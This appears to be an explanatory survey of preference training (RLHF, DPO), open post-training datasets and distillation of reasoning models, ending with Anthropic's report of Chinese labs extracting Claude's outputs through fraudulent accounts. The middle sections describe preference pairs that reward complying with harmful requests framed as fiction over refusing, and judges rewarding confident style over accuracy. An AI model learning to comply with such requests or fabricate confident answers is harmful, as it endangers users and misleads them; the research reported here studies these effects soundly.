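$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. If the first answer has a reward of 3 and the second a reward of 2, people should prefer the first about 73% of the time, since $e^3/(e^3 + e^2) \approx 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4) \approx 0.73$. Rewards of 8 and 7 give the same result. A gap in reward of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

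Nobody can observe the rewards, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. They take a tuned language model and replace its last layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust it to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores the preferred answer one point lower. Training therefore changes the model most in response to pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

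RLHF then trains the assistant on the reward model's scores. Because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, developers subtract a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for drifting from the assistant's starting version, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

This procedure is complicated and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO as a way around it. They started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the assistant that does best under the penalty is

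$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, and it is too expensive to compute. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, so $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss, again averaged over all pairs:

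$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)$$

Here $\rho_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ for the preferred answer, and $\rho_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected one.

The assistant acts as its own reward model. An answer's reward depends on how much more likely the assistant is to write it than the reference model is.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and both answers are 100 tokens long. At the start, the assistant and the reference model are identical, so the reward gap is 0 and the predicted preference is 50%. Training then raises the probability of each token in the preferred answer by 5% and lowers that of each token in the rejected answer by 5%. These small changes add up over 100 tokens, making $\rho_w$ about 4.9 and $\rho_l$ about −5.1. Their difference, multiplied by 0.1, gives a reward gap of about 1 and a predicted preference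 of 73%.

In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single requests. It needs only a file of answer pairs, which made preference training practical for small teams. The loss doesn't depend on whether the preferred answer is true or safe. If the preferred answer in a pair carries out a harmful request and the rejected one refuses, DPO trains the model to carry out the request.

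### From human judges to model judges

The best-known open dataset of human preferences is the one Anthropic published in 2022, which contains about 170,000 comparisons. Paid workers talked to Anthropic's models and compared two replies at each turn. In the "helpful" part, they asked for help and chose the more useful reply. In the "harmless" part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply, which became the rejected one. The two parts can conflict, because refusing is often the safest reply but seldom the most useful.

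Researchers still use this data to study what models learn from preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines how far such data rewards agreeing with the user. Among conversations in which users make claims, those in Anthropic's data are mostly about facts, while a newer dataset, Community Alignment, has relatively more about morals, relationships and how users see themselves. The "preferred" label therefore covers quite different kinds of disagreement in the two datasets.

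Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so UltraFeedback (2023) used GPT-4 as the judge. For each of about 64,000 requests, it gathered four answers from a pool of models, and GPT-4 scored each answer for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five widely used open DPO datasets, including UltraFeedback, and notes that when several answers are about equally good, the choice of which to call preferred can be arbitrary.

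Hugging Face used UltraFeedback to train Zephyr, released in October 2023. The company started from Mistral's seven-billion-parameter base model, tuned it on conversations generated by ChatGPT, and then applied DPO to UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings. On MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers are graded by GPT-4, Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10, compared with 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which is ten times larger. Since GPT-4 rated both the training data and the test answers, part of Zephyr's lead may come from training on the kind of answers GPT-4 rates highly.

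With Zephyr, imitation returned in another form. During DPO the student didn't copy GPT-4's answers, but it learned to write what GPT-4 rated highly.

### Tulu and Olmo

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published the fullest records of this kind of training. Its Tulu 3 models, released in November 2024, start from Meta's Llama 3.1. The preference data for the eight-billion-parameter version has 272,898 pairs, some of which use requests from UltraFeedback. A pool of 22 models wrote the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated those answers.

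Ai2 published the model from each training stage, so Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, could test whether Tulu had picked up the preferences of GPT-4o, which rated its training data. He found product categories in which GPT-4o recommends a different brand from Tulu's base model, and asked each stage of Tulu to choose between the two. DPO shifted the choice towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 percentage points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. This is direct but modest evidence that Tulu learned to imitate GPT-4o from its ratings. Parikh had to use the current GPT-4o, which may differ from the version that rated the data.

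Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 and published both its pretraining data and its post-training data, which is called Dolci. Instruction tuning for the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, used 2,268,468 examples. The *Olmo 3* report lists the source of each group of requests and which model answered them.

OpenAssistant supplied 6,800 of the requests. Ai2 discarded the volunteers' answers and had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, write new ones. Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote most of the mathematics and coding answers. To remove traces of these models, Ai2 filtered out answers that named other AI developers, contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values.

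Ai2 built the 200,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think without a judge. For each request, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer was better. Further instruction tuning on the larger model's answers made Olmo worse, but training on those same answers paired with the smaller model's improved it. A model that can no longer improve by imitating a stronger model's answers may therefore still learn from how they differ from worse ones.

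Few other developers publish as much. The report names Marin, Apertus and LLM360's K2 as comparable projects. Ai2 continued on 1 December 2026 with a four-billion-parameter research agent, released together with its data (*Introducing DR Tulu 2*). *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) mentions a next generation of Olmo in development.

### Which examples teach refusal

OpenAssistant's organisers determined much of how their models would refuse requests when they wrote the volunteers' guidelines. They told volunteers playing the user not to make requests that the assistant would have to refuse. Volunteers playing the assistant were to warn about dangers and refuse requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content, but not to reject whole subjects. Kilcher and colleagues observed that the trained models largely followed the same rules, but they gave no measurement.

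Zephyr's developers removed refusals and similar replies from its training data. They found that the model became more helpful and scored better on MT-Bench, but warned that it was likely to produce problematic text when asked.

Olmo 3 Think's instruction-tuning data includes 89,642 safety examples, 4% of the total. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tuned a partly trained Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples from the dataset to test what such examples do. They examined seven behaviours, including refusing, using bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they scored every example for its likely influence and trained again without the top 10% or 25%.

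Refusal was the only behaviour that targeted removal of examples clearly reduced more than random removal did. A model tuned only on coding problems picked up most of the other behaviours but did not refuse any more than before. Refusals returned when Rosser and Lee added the examples most closely linked to refusal. These were small training runs on one model, but they suggest that refusal depends on a recognisable set of examples more than much of an assistant's manner does.

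Preference data can undo part of this training. *Predictive Data Debugging*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, reports that DPO on Ai2's Dolci and Tulu 3 pairs raised models' general scores but made them substantially more likely to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced the change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request, often one presented as fiction, and the rejected answer refused. Training that corrected for these pairs kept most of the gain in ability without the loss of safety.

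Goodfire sells the software it used, so it has an interest in the result. But Ai2 repeats the finding in its own account, even though it reflects badly on Ai2's data. The finding also fits the tests by Latif and colleagues described earlier, in which Olmo 3 Instruct became less safe after preference training. Olmo 3 Think was trained on different pairs, and in Ai2's tests the seven-billion-parameter version's safety score rose from 65.8 to 67.7 after preference training. The effect depends on which pairs the developers choose, not on DPO itself.

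One cluster of preference pairs, unrelated to safety, involved requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The pairs favored answers containing the scene over polite refusals, and after DPO the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. Nobody had read all of the roughly 260,000 pairs, and Ai2 presumably never decided that its model should do this.

### What the records leave out

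Published datasets are good evidence of where examples came from, how many there are and which answers the developers preferred. They also let researchers remove examples and train again, which is how Rosser and Lee and Goodfire could link refusals to particular data. Reading a dataset without this kind of experiment is an unreliable way to predict a model's behaviour.

Parikh found that most language models name Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In Olmo 3's smaller model, DPO raised the probability of choosing the recommended brand over the better-known one by 24 percentage points, averaged over 26 categories. Yet a search of 260,000 preference pairs for requests for advice in these categories found only three in which the preferred answer named the recommended brand. The change extended to sauces, where the model's rate of choosing pesto rose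 from 5% before post-training to 67% after DPO. Parikh suspects that the models used to judge the answers passed on a general preference, but he could not establish how.

Removing an obvious cause of a model's habit from its training data may not change the habit. When Rosser and Lee deleted all the bold type from their training examples, Olmo used bold just as often. A likely reason is that Olmo had already seen assistant-style text, including Tulu 3 data, late in its pretraining, which someone who read only the instruction-tuning data would have missed.

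The records can also be wrong about who wrote an answer, as when OpenAssistant contributors pasted in text from ChatGPT. They also exist for only a few models, because the developers of most widely used open-weights families, including Llama and Qwen, publish the weights without the training data. Outsiders have to use those models' behavior to infer what they learned.

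## Controlled tests of what imitation teaches

The release reports could not show which of a student model's abilities came from its teacher's answers and which its base model already had. Controlled experiments can, because researchers change one thing at a time, such as the amount of imitation data. The best-known experiments first circulated in May 2023, two months after Alpaca. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained a series of students on ChatGPT's answers to see whether more imitation would close the gap with ChatGPT.

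### More data or a larger model

The team, from the University of California, Berkeley, used three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. They gathered ChatGPT answers that were already public: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They trained the models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this material.

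About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' and ChatGPT's answers to 255 new requests, without knowing which model wrote which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The researchers write that the quality of the answers surprised them at first.

Gudibande and colleagues then ran four standard tests: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions), HumanEval (programming exercises) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). However much ChatGPT text it had trained on, the 13-billion-parameter imitation model did no better than the untuned LLaMA on any of the tests, and it did worse on some. Scores rose steadily with the size of the base model. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models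 than from collecting more imitation data.

The scores are now only of historical interest, since both LLaMA and the ChatGPT of early 2023 are long out of date. The comparison still matters because it separated two explanations that the release reports had conflated.

### Broad and narrow imitation

These students were meant to copy ChatGPT across all its uses, which the paper calls broad imitation. The team also tried narrow imitation, in which a student copies the teacher on one task. For one task, ChatGPT wrote 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. For another, it summarised 200,000 passages. The table gives the percentage of factual questions answered correctly, and a score for how many words a news summary shares with a reference summary.

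| Model | Training data | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | Broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | Narrow | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | Broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | Narrow | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

Fine-tuning on narrow data closed 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA-13B and ChatGPT on factual questions, while fine-tuning on the much larger broad collection lowered LLaMA-13B's score by 5 points. Broad data did improve summaries, and it helped the smaller model almost as much as narrow data did. This is probably because the facts a summary needs are in the passage, so a model gains a lot just from learning what a summary looks like.

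The 6,000 questions probably taught the student to answer this kind of question briefly and to draw on what it had learned in pretraining, rather than teaching it many of the facts in the test. Gudibande and colleagues take the same view of fine-tuning in general, and add a warning they credit to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. If a teacher's answer contains a fact the student never learned, the training loss still rewards the student for stating it. Over many examples, the student may learn to guess confidently. The team did not test this directly, but it would explain why broad imitation made the factual scores worse.

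### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta reached a related conclusion in the same month without using a teacher model. In *LIMA* (2023), they tuned the largest LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model, on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant, and added 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

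"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning.

Crowd workers compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 requests. They judged its answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, the model Alpaca was trained to imitate. LIMA also beat a same-sized version of Alpaca trained on 52 times as many examples. In a test with the smallest LLaMA, training on sixteen times as much data did not raise the grades ChatGPT gave the model's answers, but training on more varied requests and better answers did.

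LIMA also needed few examples to learn to hold a conversation. When its fine-tuning data contained no dialogues, its developers rated 45.2% of its replies in ten test chats excellent. Adding 30 example dialogues raised this to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues are probably too few to teach a model to converse from nothing, so this is good evidence that pretraining had supplied most of the skill.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* went further and changed no parameters. A carefully written prompt with a few examples brought a base model much closer to its tuned counterparts.

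However, LIMA's headline results are all preferences or grades. The forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* objects that Zhou and colleagues reported no benchmark tests. This is a serious gap, given what the Berkeley team had found about raters.

### Why judges reward style

Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely their student models had copied ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself, when asked again, used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. After training, the length of the student's answers also rose and fell with ChatGPT's.

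In one example, someone asks ChatGPT and the student model how one machine-learning method improves on another. Both give an overview, a numbered list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the student's is completely wrong, but a reader who does not know the subject cannot tell.

Raters can see layout, tone and relevance at a glance, but they need knowledge or time to check a claim. The team had also removed programming requests because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, so the human ratings left out a subject in which the students were weak.

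Using GPT-4 as the judge did not solve this, because its verdicts followed the same trends as the workers', though it favoured ChatGPT slightly more. In LIMA's tests, as in the LMSYS study described earlier, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, so it can share their mistakes.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that a judge can strongly prefer the less accurate of two models. They trained one copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time.

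This does not happen on every task. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o preferred the specialised model, which was also more accurate. The mathematics answers followed a terse format of sub-questions and results, and GPT-4o may have penalised that format in particular. Still, choosing by win rate alone would have meant picking a model that got 85% of the mathematics problems wrong.

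Length probably matters too. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained models on the 1,000 longest answers from standard datasets. These models consistently beat those trained on LIMA's carefully selected examples when judged by GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. The researchers suggest that long answers contain more to learn from. A bias toward long answers in the judges would produce the same result, and a preference test alone cannot separate the two explanations.

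### Later tests of the hypothesis

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted their models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had nearly stopped falling after 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to thousands. Accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $b$ is a constant for each model and task. Under this rule, every tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by the same factor. Accuracy showed no sign of levelling off up to 10,000 examples, the most they tested. They call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

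*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate the two kinds of learning by changing only a model's final layer, which turns its internal state into word probabilities. This reproduced a tuned model's safe and non-toxic answers, but not its scores on mathematics or TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

Much of this dispute comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced both words with a measurable quantity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

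$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, an adapter or compressed training examples, all of which count towards its length. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that short programs are enough for many tasks that would be hard without the model.

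No one can compute the minimum program length exactly, so the team searched for short programs that worked. On GSM8K, the untuned models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so the ability must have come from pretraining.

But even with programs of several gigabytes, the best score the team could reach with the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, was 58.4%, compared with 82.8% with the finished assistant. SmolLM3's developers had included GSM8K's training problems in the later stages of training, which may explain part of the difference. The measure also does not count the work of finding the program. These results support LIMA's claim that a little tuning can improve a model a lot and its critics'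 claim that more tuning improves it further.

### Training on explanations

Most of the answers in the 2023 experiments gave a conclusion and little of the reasoning behind it. Microsoft tried to fix this with Orca, also in 2023. *TraceForge* (2026) describes Orca as learning from explanations written by larger models, so that it could copy the steps that led to an answer.

Suppose the task is to work out a customer's change from £50 after buying three tickets at £14 each. A student model trained on only the answer, £8, has to multiply and subtract before it writes anything. If the teacher model writes that three tickets cost £42 and that £50 minus £42 is £8, the student learns to predict one easy step at a time. When it later works alone, it can also read its own intermediate results.

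In the notation used earlier, the teacher now supplies reasoning $r$ as well as an answer $y$, and the loss has two parts:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, r, y_{<t})$$

The first sum trains the student to write the reasoning, and the second trains it to finish with the answer. Answer-only training leaves out $r$. Training on explanations is still imitation, and a student could copy their style as easily as it copies a numbered list. Tests with checkable answers can show whether it learns more than style.

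### DeepSeek-R1's students, s1 and OpenThoughts

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a teacher model with much better explanations for other models to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In the first version, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model also wrote longer solutions and began to check and revise its work.

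DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on worked solutions from R1. It did not train these models with reinforcement learning. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), DeepSeek found that training a small model to imitate R1 worked better than giving it the same reinforcement learning as R1. The two largest models outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematics tasks.

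In the same month, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that far fewer examples could produce much of the gain. They collected 59,029 questions, mainly in mathematics and science, and had Google's reasoning model Gemini Flash Thinking write solutions. They discarded questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 fields, favouring those with long solutions. Tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre chips.

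| Model | Worked solutions in tuning | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions. DeepSeek's student model closed 86% of the gap between the Qwen assistant and R1 on AIME, and 58% on GPQA. AIME has only 30 problems, so s1's gain there was seven more correct answers. Muennighoff and colleagues gained two more with budget forcing, in which a program added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning and made it continue.

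Only 53.6% of s1's training solutions reached the right answer. The team kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. The student still improved, which suggests it learned a way of working more than it learned mathematics. The choice of questions mattered a great deal, though. Other selections of 1,000 questions, such as random ones or those with the longest solutions, gave AIME scores about 30% lower on average. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000.

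The OpenThoughts project set out to find and publish good training data for distilled reasoning models, and *OpenThoughts* (2025) also tested how reliable such models are. The researchers changed details of simple logic puzzles without changing the method needed to solve them. Distilled models did much better on average than ordinary assistants, including some far larger ones, but their scores varied widely between versions of the same puzzle. A model that had fully learned the method should solve every version about equally often.

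### The same teacher with and without its reasoning

DeepSeek's and s1's results do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because their students also differ from older ones in base model, teacher and questions. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) held all three fixed in *Scale or Reason?*. Their teacher, a large Qwen3 model, answered every request twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, and they trained matching Qwen2.5 students on each set of answers. Three judge models then compared only the students' final answers with reference answers, so a long and impressive solution did not by itself raise the score.

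The table shows scores after training on 1.3 million general requests, first without the teacher's reasoning and then with it.

| Student's parameters | Open-ended mathematics | Other open-ended tasks | General multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 → 22.4 | 24.9 → 41.3 | 49.6 → 43.5 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 → 55.4 | 52.2 → 64.7 | 72.0 → 75.6 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 → 74.7 | 66.1 → 74.2 | 82.3 → 90.4 |
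| Teacher | 92.1 | 84.4 | 95.4 |

In mathematics, a three-billion-parameter student trained on worked solutions did better than one almost five times its size trained without them. This is the cleanest evidence that students learn something from worked solutions that they don't learn from ordinary answers. However, worked solutions are 5 to 20 times as long, so training and running a model on them takes more computing. With the same amount of computing, a larger student trained on ordinary answers usually did as well or better. The exceptions were open-ended tasks with students of seven billion parameters or more.

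Newer teachers produce similar results. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a three-billion-parameter Llama solved 0.76% of GSM8K problems before training and 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone. When the training data included reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, it solved 52% to 55%. The starting score below 1% suggests that the model was hardly attempting the task in the required form, so part of the gain is probably the kind of unlocking that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured. On MATH, a harder test, the model scored 11.25% after training on answers alone and between 12% and 16% after training with reasoning.

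Training on a teacher's reasoning also helps students that act as agents. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a student that learned from Gemini 3 Pro to carry out tasks on websites. It succeeded on 41.5% of tasks, but on only 33.6% when the researchers deleted the teacher's reasoning from its training data. Cutting each passage of reasoning to 250 characters lowered the success rate further, to 26.8%, possibly because the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought.

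A worked solution helps a student model only if the model can nearly follow it. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models the first quarter, half or three-quarters of correct solutions and had them complete the rest. On the same 1,000 solutions, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, succeeded 71.0% of the time, and the four-billion-parameter model 91.9%. Nearly all the difference came from solutions on which the smallest model was unreliable.

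### Whether the new results refute the old one

The results since 2025 mostly fit the 2023 finding. Gudibande and colleagues had said that better base models matter most, and s1 started from a Qwen model that could already solve 84% of MATH500. Alibaba had pretrained Qwen on material that improves its mathematics, so a small set of examples could draw out much that the model had already learned. Gudibande and colleagues had also found that narrow imitation works, and s1 was trained on a narrow set of questions, including AIME problems from 1983 to 2021, and tested on the 2024 AIME.

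The Berkeley team's 2023 advice to improve base models instead of imitating now looks too strong, because DeepSeek's students made very large gains through imitation alone. Imitation can also work without narrow data. In *Scale or Reason?*, the larger students improved across the board after training on general requests, as long as the teacher's reasoning was included. The Berkeley team had allowed for something like this when they wrote that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data.

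Their result on facts still stands. The general open-ended tests used by Boizard and colleagues either supply a passage or check whether the model follows instructions. Unlike Natural Questions, they do not test recall of facts. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students had answered correctly before distillation but got wrong afterwards. On factual questions, the students usually made up answers because they had picked up the teacher's confidence without its knowledge, and extra reasoning cannot recover facts a model never learned.

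The problem of copied style also appears in models trained on R1's reasoning. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek's six students with ordinary assistants from the same families on tasks that people had also done. The students were more accurate on average, at 90.0% against 85.7%. But the correlation between how much a model wrote and how long people took on a problem was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the ordinary assistants and 0.34 for the students. The students had learned to write long reasoning like R1's, but not to adjust its length to the problem as R1 does. Human solving time may be a poor measure of how much a model needs to write, and a model can be right without matching it, but the result suggests that a long solution is not reliable evidence of careful thought.

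### General ability

An experiment like the one by Boizard and colleagues can show that a particular kind of training data caused a particular change in score, but not that a student has become more capable in general. Any set of benchmarks covers only a few kinds of task, and gains on some often come with losses on others.

In the same study, the team trained some students only on mathematics problems with the teacher's reasoning, and others on the same problems with only short answers. On general open-ended tasks, the smallest student trained on the reasoning scored 8.2, compared with 31.8 for the same-sized student trained on short answers. At 14 billion parameters, the student trained on the reasoning scored only 1.6 points lower. Someone who tested only the larger students, or only their mathematics, would have missed the loss in general ability.

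Performance on familiar tasks is also a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. In *EKLAV* (2026), student models learned to rank tables by relevance. Those that copied the teacher's full reasoning did better than answer-only students on every test that resembled the training data, but worse on three of the four that did not. The paper's method keeps the reasoning as context but drops the first sum from the loss above, so the student reads the teacher's steps without reproducing them. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that most students performed better after distillation than before, but that on some tasks at least one performed worse.

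General scores often hardly change. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports scores on four general benchmarks before and after student models learned to act as agents. The average for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 was 66.2% both before and after ordinary distillation, although its MMLU score fell by almost a point. This suggests that a model can learn a new skill without losing much general ability, but it doesn't support the idea that learning one skill from a strong teacher improves the model's other skills.

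Unknown pretraining data limits all of these comparisons. If a base model's pretraining data included a test's questions, or many like them, fine-tuning on a few examples can bring out answers that look like new ability. Muennighoff and colleagues removed questions from their 1,000 examples that overlapped with their tests, but they could not do the same for Alibaba's pretraining data for Qwen. Researchers can check for such overlap in fully open models such as Olmo 3, and testing on problems written after a model's release avoids it.

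## Imitation at industrial scale in company disclosures and documents

Stanford's Alpaca team spent less than $600 to make a small model answer like one of OpenAI's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued on Twitter in March 2023 that a company that lets others use its model, even for a fee, is "giving away your business crown jewels to competitors". A rival with a base model could train it on the company's answers instead of building its own fine-tuning data. If the law kept such copies off the market, he expected people to share them on BitTorrent. He thought AI companies would make profits only if their advantage came from something other than the model's abilities, if they hid its inputs and outputs from customers, or if they could sue imitators.

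Part of what Yudkowsky feared came true. In the Berkeley experiments of 2023, student models copied ChatGPT's manner but gained little of its general ability, so companies had less to lose from imitation than he feared. The risk grew once teacher models wrote out their reasoning, which gave student models more to learn from. By 2026, American companies were accusing Chinese rivals of collecting millions of answers from their models. Several of the accused companies publish their own models' weights, so the copies didn't need to be shared over BitTorrent.

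His prediction about profits is harder to judge. Osmonbekov (2026) quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, who thinks that copying might even confirm the value of the original. Rolfes compares the choice to buying a new car or a used one, and says that American businesses do not yet trust the cheaper Chinese models. His opinion is about buyers in mid-2026 and could soon be out of date.

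### Terms of use and the law

Distillation is legal and common, but American companies forbid some uses of it. According to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without its permission. Customers accept these terms, but it is less clear what they mean for people who never did, such as builders who collect answers that others have posted online, as Vicuna's did.

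Anthropic also does not sell access to its model, Claude, in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, citing national security. A Chinese laboratory that uses Claude through a false account therefore breaks Anthropic's rules even before it trains a model on Claude's outputs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines "illicit distillation" as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. The term is the company's own, not a legal category. Some of the conduct Anthropic alleges, such as paying with stolen credit cards, would be fraud however the buyer used the model's answers. American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation when Osmonbekov wrote in June 2026.

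Many people had little sympathy for Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that the company had agreed five months earlier to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. American AI companies also defend their own mass collection of text as fair use. This history affects how fair the complaint sounds, but has no bearing on whether the false accounts existed.

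### Anthropic's first disclosure

Anthropic published its first disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on 23 February 2026. It describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributes them to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, politically safe rewordings |
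| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, coordinating tools |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for less than 1%, but that is still nearly three times the size of Alpaca's training set.

Besides collecting answers to copy, DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a list of criteria, as a reward model does in RLHF. It also had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and reword questions about dissidents and party leaders to pass censorship. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the rewordings to train its own models to steer away from such subjects.

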